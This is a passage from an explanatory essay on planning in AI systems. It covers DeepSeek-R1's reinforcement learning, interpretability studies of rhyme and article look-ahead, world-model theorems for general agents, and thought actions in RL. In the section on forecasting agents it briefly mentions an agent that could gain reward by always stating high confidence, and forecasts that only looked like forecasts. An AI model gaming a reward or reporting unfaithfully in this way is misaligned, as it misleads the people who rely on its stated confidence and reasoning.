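$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then increases

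$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta D_i\Bigr]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Making a correct answer more likely increases the sum until $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$, and clipping removes any further gain. The term $D_i$ estimates how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and its coefficient $\beta$ was only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to the original model.

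The advantage applies to the whole answer. If a correct answer contains a false start, a check and a second attempt, the update makes all of them more likely, along with any useless remarks. But over many questions, useful checks should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, whereas useless remarks should not. The next section covers a formal account of when training reinforces such thinking.

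Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although nothing in the reward favoured length. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. The longer answers may explain part of this increase. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

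In one example, an intermediate version of the model had to solve $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, then stopped and returned to the original equation to recheck each step. Text like this can meet all three conditions for planning, because the model proposes an approach, works out where it leads and changes course if the result looks wrong. The third condition holds only if the text determines the answer, which matters for judging whether written reasoning can be trusted.

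The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further training on examples and human preferences. It solved 61.8% of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or fragments of words) before answering. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easier problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

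More text alone does not explain the difference. In DeepSeek's tests, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, whereas R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. A possible explanation is that a later step in one long answer can correct an earlier one, which is impossible across separate attempts. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the two models also differ in other ways.

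### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

DeepSeek also tried the loop of search and training that had worked for AlphaZero. It prompted the model to divide its answers into reasoning steps and used a tree search to explore possible steps, guided by a network that estimated their value.

The first difficulty was the number of possible continuations. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, but this could trap the model in solutions that were only locally good. The second difficulty was training the value network, which estimates whether partial reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Its errors affected every step of the search.

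*DeepSeek-R1* reports that tree search can improve answers when a good value network already exists, but that the cycle in which search and the network were meant to improve each other failed. The paper adds that this does not rule out the method, and research on it has continued, including the work on distilling search into language models mentioned in the first section.

This result weakens the earlier objection to Branwen's view, which was that programmers still gain a great deal by writing the search themselves. They did in Go, but not in DeepSeek's experiments with language. The comparison favours policy gradients partly because tree search handles language badly, so it does not show that R1-Zero's written planning is as thorough as a search through a well-defined game.

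### What reinforcement learning adds to pretraining

R1-Zero's pretraining text included many human explanations of mathematics, and the model could already solve some AIME problems before reinforcement learning. In the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation unlock this potential.

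Under the GRPO formula, a model needs some initial ability to learn from accuracy rewards. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same accuracy reward, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 1.6% for a model that solves it 0.1% of the time.

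DeepSeek's early experiments fit this explanation. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve. But size was not the only factor, because the same kind of training worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. It scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version.

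DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Qwen2-Math-7B therefore could not have learned from the published output of reasoning models how to check its work and backtrack, but it could have learned this from people who wrote out their corrections.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train two three-billion-parameter models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, and Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its work, backtracked and set subgoals, while Llama rarely did. Llama improved as much as Qwen when the researchers trained it on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning. This worked even when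 the examples ended in wrong answers, so Llama seems to have lacked the habits themselves.

Another test gives the model many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, also from 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one or a few attempts but worse with many.

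Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, and training produces a model that always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the score rises from 5% to 60%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model would solve 99.4% of the problems and the trained model still only 60%. Training has made the model far more reliable but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

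More attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A base model's success after hundreds of attempts therefore does not prove that it ever reasoned correctly. Nvidia researchers also replied in *ProRL* that longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks produced a model that solved some problems its base model never solved, however many attempts the base model was given.

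Creating and selecting are hard to separate, because selection among existing habits can produce a plan that the base model would practically never have written. Suppose a solution needs ten unusual steps, each of which the base model takes 10% of the time. The base model would write the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. If training rewards each step separately on easier problems, it can make every step common, and the model can then write the whole solution often enough for it to be seen.

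DeepSeek's results also show that reinforcement learning can fail to discover better reasoning that a model is evidently able to learn. It brought a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 47.0% on AIME, but the same base model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1 or an earlier version of it. Even a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 55.5%.

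*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addressed the question in an artificial environment with controlled pretraining data. An agent had to make items from other items by following recipes, sometimes over many steps. Models whose pretraining examples described how each action changed the state handled long tasks better than models that learned only to predict actions. Single-step examples were not enough to teach long plans, but a small number of long examples helped substantially.

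Men and colleagues found that whether reinforcement learning then helped depended on the length of the task and the quality of the pretraining data. It was unnecessary in one region, effective in another, and not supported by the pretrained model in a third. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step task 35% of the time and a fifty-step task 0.5% of the time. A group of 16 attempts at the longer task would contain a success only about 8% of the time. When a good teacher model instead scored every token the agent wrote, training worked over a wider range of tasks.

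These results support a limited form of convergence. Policy gradient training can turn occasional checking and backtracking into a regular method of solving problems, and it may combine simple habits into new strategies. But when the pretrained model almost never succeeds, training has few successes to reinforce.

### Agents that predict before they act

Later work trains language-model agents to write down what they expect to happen. In *Internalizing the Future* (June 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on web search and mathematics. Before each action, the agent writes a short forecast and an estimate of its chance of success. The estimate serves as a written version of the action's value.

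Zhang and colleagues first trained the agent on example forecasts and then with reinforcement learning. The agent learned to write text that looked like a forecast but often had little to do with what happened next. They concluded that these stages of training are good at drawing out an ability the model already has but bad at adding a new one, so they added an earlier stage that used a large collection of recorded tasks. At selected points in each record, a language model had added a summary of what came next and an estimated chance of success, and the agent had to learn to predict both from the preceding steps.

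In the reinforcement learning stage, the agent earns a reward if events it predicted actually occur. A second reward checks its stated chance of success, $q$, against the result $I$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$I-(q-I)^2$$

An agent that states an 80% chance of success gets 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. If its true chance is 30%, it does best on average by stating 30%. The training also uses $q$ to reward individual actions, so without this scoring an agent could get more reward by always stating high confidence.

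The method did better than the other training methods in the study. The agent writes out a course of action and evaluates it, which meets the first two conditions for planning, but the format does not require it to compare alternatives. The better score also does not prove that the forecast determines the action. Researchers could test this by replacing the forecast and checking whether the agent acts differently.

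In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) distinguish a plan that a coding agent writes before starting work from habits such as when to stop reading files and start editing. The agent's model runs inside a program called a scaffold, which gives it tools and encourages particular habits. The researchers tested models with 30 to 32 billion parameters on 500 real software problems. One model solved 49.7% of them in OpenHands, the scaffold used in its training, but only 20.4% in a minimal scaffold. Asking two models to write a plan before starting work raised their scores by about two points in each of two other scaffolds.

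Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the drop to planning habits that suit only one scaffold. This is plausible, but some of the figures don't support it. One model fell to 8.4% in a scaffold mainly because the scaffold could not read its command format. An untrained base model also fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in the minimal scaffold, a proportionally larger drop than that of the model that fell to 20.4%. Giving the agents a plan from a stronger model helped more than changing the scaffold hurt, which shows that they could use good plans even when they did not produce them.

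### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model may also plan without writing the plan down. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes rhyming couplets (described in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the Plan?*, 2026). Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line. At the end of the first line, its activations already contained a component that represented "rabbit".

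When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this component, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The change affected the middle of the line as well as the last word. When they added a component for "green", the model ended the line with that word even though it did not rhyme. The model had therefore represented a word in advance and used it to choose the words before it. But the evidence came from a few examples, and outside researchers could not repeat the experiment because the model's weights are not public.

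### The accountant test

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for similar mechanisms in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, whose weights are public. They say that a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that does two things:

1. It causes the model to produce that word or concept.
2. It causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

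The second requirement excludes many cases in which a model only represents a later word in advance. After "the capital of Texas", for example, a model may represent "Austin" before it writes "is". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so representing "Austin" has no effect on that choice.

In the simplest test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and the model can reliably choose "an" over "a" only if it has already worked out the noun. The smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", the more common article. Larger models did better on "an", and the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

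Hanna and Ameisen then broke the network's computation into features, each of which ideally represents one concept. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely when the model had correctly chosen it. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely when the model had failed to choose it. Changing them had almost no effect when "a" was correct, probably because the model chooses "a", the more common article, by default.

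Most of the effect of the "accountant" feature on the probability of "an" passes through later features that select the article. When the researchers changed the feature again but held the network's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. This counts against the simpler explanation that the feature raises the probability of "an" directly, as a learned association. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explanation is less plausible for sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the larger models also chose the correct verb. Smaller models could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog".

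This is good evidence of look-ahead, but it does not show that the model meets all three conditions for planning. Nothing shows that the model evaluates "accountant" by its consequences or compares it with another course of action. The noun is simply the answer to the question, and the article has to agree with it.

### Couplets in open models

The same Qwen models rarely planned a line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that detect this position make the model attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound. A model can rhyme this way without choosing the final word in advance.

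To test for planning, researchers intervened at the end of the first line, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a new one. The largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features influence the final word. The researchers then removed the last word from both the altered second line and the original one, and asked the model to complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with either line, so the wording of the altered line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original wording did.

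Larger models sometimes prepared a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about internal planning from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over first lines ending in one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at one point near the end of a new first line. Without this change, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

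Maar and colleagues then showed the models second lines without their first lines, removed the last word, and asked the models to supply it. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, and in most of them, lines produced under steering led to the new rhyme almost as reliably. Steering a model towards a different answer to a question also changed its choice of "a" or "an" in all 23 models. The researchers therefore call this kind of planning universal, starting from one billion parameters.

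Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where the information about the rhyme is located. They used pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While a model processed the first version, they replaced its activations at one position with those from the second, then checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the share of completions with the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer.

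| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of 14 models, only Google's Gemma-3-27B made substantial use of the line break. It moves information about the rhyme to the line break at around layer 30, mainly through five attention heads. In the other models, replacing the line break changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. Probes could still read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, so the information was present there even though these models made little or no use of it. Each rate comes from only five pairs of lines, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too large for the small sample to matter much.

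### Where the rhyme studies disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues could steer every model by changing its activations at the last word of the first line, and they take this as evidence that a plan for the next line exists there. Ma and Rui describe the same position as the rhyme word that the model keeps using. Changing the activations there might alter a plan, or it might only change which sound the model later retrieves. A change at the line break is better evidence of a plan because a line break has no sound. Even there, Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their experiment doesn't test whether the model prepared the words before it.

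Hanna and Ameisen differ from Maar and colleagues over this preparation, but they also used different tests. When Maar and colleagues remove the first line, a single suggestive word can reveal the rhyme, as "golden" does before "light". Hanna and Ameisen keep steering the model, and this steering may favour the new rhyme so strongly that small differences between the two lines no longer matter. Both sets of results would make sense if models usually begin to prepare a rhyme only a few words before it. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry much of the information about the rhyme, and these mostly affected word choice towards the end of the line.

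The results on articles conflict more directly, since the smallest Qwen models always chose "a" in one study and changed their choice in the other. The steering vector may partly explain this, because Maar and colleagues computed it from questions whose answers need "a" and questions whose answers need "an". If the model's activations already contained information about the article, the vector would include it and could change the article without going through the planned noun. Hanna and Ameisen's test, which held the other features fixed, addresses this problem more directly, so their evidence that the ability grows with model size is more convincing than the claim that it is universal.

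### Look-ahead without reward

Pretraining only increases the probability that the model gives to the next word of an existing text, and does not maximise a reward from an environment. Look-ahead can still help because people choose many words with later ones in mind. If a model gives "an" a probability of 20% before "accountant", its loss on that word is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. If it works out the noun first and gives "an" 90%, the loss falls to 0.11. As with Leela's network, training a model to predict a planner's choices can teach it look-ahead, even without a reward for outcomes.

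The benefit is smaller for a line of verse. Many words can lead up to the same rhyme, so knowing the rhyme often does little to predict the next word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their loss. They also point out that during pretraining the model always continues from the real text. If it wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", and the model never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. In reinforcement learning it continues from its own words, so poor preparation can reduce its reward later.

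Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-trained models than in their base versions, which fits this explanation. But instruction training changes many things at once and often includes imitation as well as reinforcement learning. A better test would measure the same model's preparation for rhymes before and after reinforcement learning alone.

None of these experiments shows an internal plan longer than a line of verse. The open models in them have at most 70 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen note that the Qwen models they studied struggle with complex planning tasks, so those models can't be used to look for longer plans. More capable models may form longer plans, but they have less need to keep them in their activations, because anything they write down remains available at every later step.

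## Theorems on what a capable agent must contain

A theorem can cover every agent that performs well enough, whatever method trained it, whereas experiments on trained networks give evidence only about the networks that researchers examined. One recent theorem shows that an agent able to reach many different goals must have learned how its environment works. Whether such an agent must also plan depends largely on how much it can store and compute.

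### Reading the environment from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set out to prove that sufficiently general agents must learn an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no such model, because the world can serve as its own model. Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. Actions may have random results, but the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as part of its input and chooses its actions without randomness.

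A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get to the kitchen at some point, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible chance, where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must reach it at least 72% of the time.

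Anyone who can see which action such an agent would choose for each goal can estimate $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The method works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose the floor of the grid in the first section is slippery, so that moving up from A works with some unknown probability $P$ and otherwise leaves the agent at A. A researcher can offer the agent a goal with two routes to success:

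- move left first, then try moving up from A 25 times, with at most $k$ successes;
- move right first, then try moving up from A 25 times, with more than $k$ successes.

The agent cannot influence how the tries turn out, so its first move is a bet on the number of successes. Moving left is certain to be correct when $k$ is 25, and moving right is usually correct when $k$ is 0. The agent switches from one move to the other at a value of $k$ close to $25P$, and dividing that value by 25 gives the estimate of $P$.

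An agent with a failure rate above zero may switch slightly too early or too late. Let $X$ be the number of successes in $N$ tries. The agent can bet on "at most $k$" only if $\Pr(X \le k) \ge (1-\delta)\Pr(X > k)$, and a similar condition applies to the other bet. If $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which it bets on "at most $k$", then

$$\Pr(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}, \qquad \Pr(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

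With $\delta = 0$ both fractions are one half, so $k^*$ is a median of $X$. For larger failure rates the proof uses a version of Chebyshev's inequality, by which the chance that $X$ lies $t$ or more standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and likewise below it. Together with the two conditions, this gives $t^2 \le 1/(1-\delta)$, so $k^*$ cannot be far from the mean. Since $N$ tries require $n = 2N+1$ subgoals, the error of the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

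$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, 51 subgoals and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.105, but the real error is only 0.02. The chance of at most 11 successes in 25 tries is 34.5%, which is too low for the agent to bet on, so it must switch at 12 or 13, giving an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

The bound shrinks slowly as goals get longer. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 in the same example takes about 5,600 subgoals. An unreliable agent's behaviour can still reveal a lot about the environment if its goals are long enough, because a failure rate of 0.9 with 451 subgoals gives the same bound as a failure rate of 0.1 with 51. The bound is less informative for rare events. If $P$ is 0.001, the bound for 51 subgoals and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0067, almost seven times $P$, so a capable agent may contain almost no information about them.

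Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. All of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. However, the programmers had given these agents a learned world model and a planner. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent trained without a model acquires one.

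### Agents that care only about the next step

The theorem applies only to agents with multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent's goals all concern the next state, its policy cannot be used to bound any transition probability, even if the agent always chooses perfectly.

A single choice shows which action is more likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Suppose every action reaches the target with probability 0.01 in one environment and 0.99 in another. An agent that always moves left is optimal in both, so you cannot tell from its behaviour which one it is in. With a long either-or goal, the probability affects which option is better, because the choice depends on how often something happens in repeated tries.

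### Hidden states and agents that randomise

The original theorem allows random environments but requires an agent that does not randomise and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker. With $P = 0.5$, 25 tries and a failure rate of 0.1, the new bound is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

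The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit and refer to the true states. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all 25 tries without knowing where it is, and it can reach a goal state without noticing. Its only informed decision is the first move, for which it needs to know $P$. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long could also make the result false.

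Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough to estimate the probability of success, $P$, if the agent does not randomise. The researcher can ask the agent to choose between $r$ successes in a row, with probability $P^r$, and $m$ failures in a row, with probability $(1-P)^m$. Its choices for different values of $r$ and $m$ narrow down $P$, and for long goals the error bound shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

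*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related theorems that assume only that the agent does well on average over a specified set of bets, rather than on every goal. If one bet succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that picks the worse one with probability $w$ loses a fraction $2w/3$ of the best possible success rate. An average loss of 0.1 on bets like these means that the agent chooses wrongly at most 15% of the time. Averaged over many bets, this limit on errors is enough to recover approximate transition probabilities.

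Nayebi's and Cifuentes's results on hidden states seem to conflict but are compatible, because in both cases the agent has to know only what its goals test. Nayebi tests the agent on future observations, whereas Cifuentes uses goals about the hidden states themselves. Nayebi writes that when states are hidden, good performance does not allow anyone to recover the true transition probabilities without further assumptions, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. The agent must still have a memory that distinguishes between histories when they lead to clearly different predictions.

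### Why a world model is not yet planning

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could instead look up its moves in a table. Their test environment has 20 states and five actions, which gives 2,000 transition probabilities (20 × 5 × 20). With 25 tries per probability, the table would need 50,000 first moves to cover the proof's goals from a given starting state, plus 400 entries for how to get from each state to any other. The agent would do as well as possible on every goal the proof uses, and a researcher could recover a model of the environment from the table.

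The table agent acts without forming courses of action or predicting their consequences. Someone must have worked out the table's entries beforehand, as with the chess endgame databases that Branwen mentioned. The theorem is about information that the policy determines, and the same information can come from a planner or from stored answers. The random walker in the version with hidden states is another example, since it does nothing intelligent after one well-informed bet.

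The theorem also implies little about agents trained for a single reward. An agent that only has to reach X on the fifteen-square grid needs one move for each square. There are $4^{15}$ such policies, so a policy can carry at most 30 bits of information, far too few to specify many probabilities accurately. The Sokoban agent and MuZero don't accept arbitrary goals as input, so nobody can offer them the bets in the proof. Language models accept goals in words and come closer to the theorem's definition of a general agent. But they act in partly hidden, changing environments, and nobody has shown that their failure rate stays under a fixed limit across such a wide set of goals.

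A stronger claim is that any system that steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of outcomes must contain both a world model and a search process. The LessWrong post *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* treats this as an open question. One commenter gave the example of a black hole, which forces its surroundings into a narrow range of states but has neither. A proof would at least need a definition of steering that excludes such cases.

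### Actions that only change an agent's thoughts

Writing out a thought earns no reward and does not change the outside world, so it is not obvious why training DeepSeek-R1 for reward led it to do so. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies when this happens by extending the standard model of reinforcement learning. The agent has a thought state $\tau$ in addition to the environment's state $s$. At each step it takes either an ordinary action or a thought action, which changes only $\tau$, gives no reward and takes one time step. The paper assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise an agent might keep thinking to postpone a penalty. It also assumes that some positive reward is always within reach and that thought actions have predictable results.

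Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never takes a thought action. Suppose it did, and took $k$ of them in state $s$ before acting in thought state $\tilde\tau$. Then

$$v(s,\tau) = \gamma^k\, v(s,\tilde\tau)$$

where $v$ is the expected return and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is below 1. The policy could get the larger value $v(s,\tilde\tau)$ by doing immediately what it would have done after thinking, so it was not optimal.

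Thinking can still appear on the way to the optimum. Hanna and Corrado studied policy iteration, which works out the value of every state under the current policy and then switches each state to the action that looks best. Most model-free methods do something similar with estimates. For an ordinary action $a$ and a thought action $c$ that leads to thought state $\tau'$, the values are

$$q(s,\tau,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(s',\tau)\bigr], \qquad q(s,\tau,c) = \gamma\, v(s,\tau')$$

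If the agent was acting directly in $(s,\tau)$ and policy iteration switches it to the thought $c$, which leads to thought state $\tau'$, then $v(s,\tau')$ must be greater than $v(s,\tau)$. Learning therefore selects a thought only if the agent already behaves better in the resulting thought state, and by enough to make up for the delay.

Their example is a row of ten squares with a reward at the right-hand end and two thought states. The starting policy always moves away from the reward in $\tau_0$ and towards it in $\tau_1$. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent five moves from the reward expects $0.9^4 = 0.66$ in $\tau_1$ and nothing in $\tau_0$. From $\tau_0$, switching to $\tau_1$ is worth $0.9 \times 0.66 = 0.59$, while moving right is worth nothing because the agent would then turn back under the old policy. After one round of improvement, the agent therefore thinks first and then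 walks to the reward.

In later rounds, the agent starts moving right without thinking first in the squares near the reward, since the policy in the next square is now good too. This change spreads back along the row, and after ten rounds the agent no longer thinks in any square. Here thinking lets the agent use a good policy it already has early on, and learning then copies that policy to the situations where it was missing.

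Thoughts can also make a reward easier to find. Suppose random exploration reaches the goal once in 1,000 attempts in one thought state and once in ten in another, and the agent switches to the better one 5% of the time. It then reaches the goal at least once in 200 attempts on average. Hanna and Corrado proved that thought actions lower a standard bound on the difficulty of a learning problem in cases like this.

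### The addition test and the gridworld

If the theory applies to language models, a useful thought should raise a model's chance of success before any reinforcement learning. Hanna and Corrado gave 11 models 1,000 addition problems, each with five four-digit numbers. In one condition, the prompt contained only the problem, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. In the other, it also included the partial sums, up to "20018 + 6850 =", so the model only had to do the last addition.

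| Model | Sum only | With partial sums |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Tulu-2-7b | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 4.9% | 91.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 96.1% |

Accuracy rose for all 11 models, but the prompt supplied correct partial sums, so each model had only a single addition left to do. The test confirms that these models do better when the right thought is already in the prompt. It doesn't show how often they would write that thought themselves or, since no reinforcement learning followed, whether they would learn to.

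The gridworld experiment did include learning. An agent on a 5×5 grid could move or output the letter A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado first trained a transformer to imitate an agent that went to the lower right corner after outputting A and to the upper left corner after outputting B. They then used REINFORCE to train it on a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left one. Success earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0.

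The pretrained agent with access to the letters learned much faster than the others. Two agents without pretraining never learned the task, with or without letters. The successful agent output letters on about 30% of its steps at first and about 15% later, or roughly two letters in a 14-step episode. A trained agent output A, went to the lower right, output B and went to the upper left.

A pretrained agent that could not output letters also began to learn, but needed many more rounds of training. Hanna and Corrado found that ordinary moves could serve as thoughts. For example, after two or three moves down in a row, the agent tended to continue to the lower right corner. Such sequences were harder to discover than a single letter.

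The letters A and B trigger habits that the agent learned by imitation. The agent does not have to predict where a habit leads or compare it with another, so this kind of thinking need not be planning. Hanna and Corrado say that their model contains no forward prediction or search. The theory explains why training would reinforce a line of text that improves the answer, but that line might be a plan or just a phrase that triggers a better habit.

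### Policies with more time to compute

The proof that an optimal agent never thinks assumes that the agent can produce the right action in one step. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It treats a policy as a computer program that reads the state as a binary string and must choose between two actions within a time limit that depends on the string's length. All programs must also be shorter than a fixed size.

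Their first theorem is that for many pairs of time limits, there is a task on which some policy with the longer limit is perfect and every policy with the shorter one does arbitrarily badly. The gap can be modest. Limits that grow like $\ell^2$ and $\ell^3$ for a state of length $\ell$ are far enough apart.

The proof adapts a classic argument about computing time. Each state contains the code of a program followed by padding. If that program would finish within the shorter time limit, the correct action is the opposite of the one it would choose. A policy with the shorter limit is therefore wrong whenever a state contains its own code with enough padding. A policy with the longer limit has time to run the program and do the opposite. Each mistake carries a penalty of $R$, so raising $R$ makes policies with the shorter limit arbitrarily bad.

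The task lasts only one step, so the agent cannot use the extra time to plan ahead in the environment. The task is also very artificial. If programs can be up to 1,000 bits long, a policy encounters its own code about once in $2 \times 10^{301}$ episodes, and the penalty has to be enormous to make up for how rarely this happens. The theorem shows that thinking time can be indispensable in principle, but not how often it matters in tasks people care about.

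A second theorem concerns generalisation. The agent starts with a similar string and must give a correct answer at every step. Each step shortens the string by one symbol, and the agent gets a reward only when the padding is gone, so longer strings make longer tasks. Training uses a finite set of short strings, so a policy with little time can do perfectly in training by memorising the answers. It fails on infinitely many longer strings, whereas some policy with more time succeeds on all of them. Ghugare and colleagues take this as support for the idea that policies with less time learn heuristics, while those with more time can learn the correct algorithm. But a policy with more time can also memorise the training answers, and the theorem doesn't prove that training would find the policy that generalises.

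### Thirty-one tasks and larger networks

To test whether more time helps in practice, Ghugare and colleagues built a network that passes its input through the same small block of layers several times before it acts. More passes take more time without adding parameters. They trained it from scratch on 31 tasks. Four involve carrying boxes to targets on a grid, much as in Sokoban, and two are versions of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one switch also flips its neighbours. In the other 25, a simulated robot or other agent learns from recorded data how to reach goals.

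On most tasks, performance improved with more passes, and on some it was up to ten times higher with ten passes than with one. In the box and switch puzzles, the gains often peaked at five passes. Among the tasks with recorded data, those requiring long sequences of manipulation benefited most, while navigation improved only slightly.

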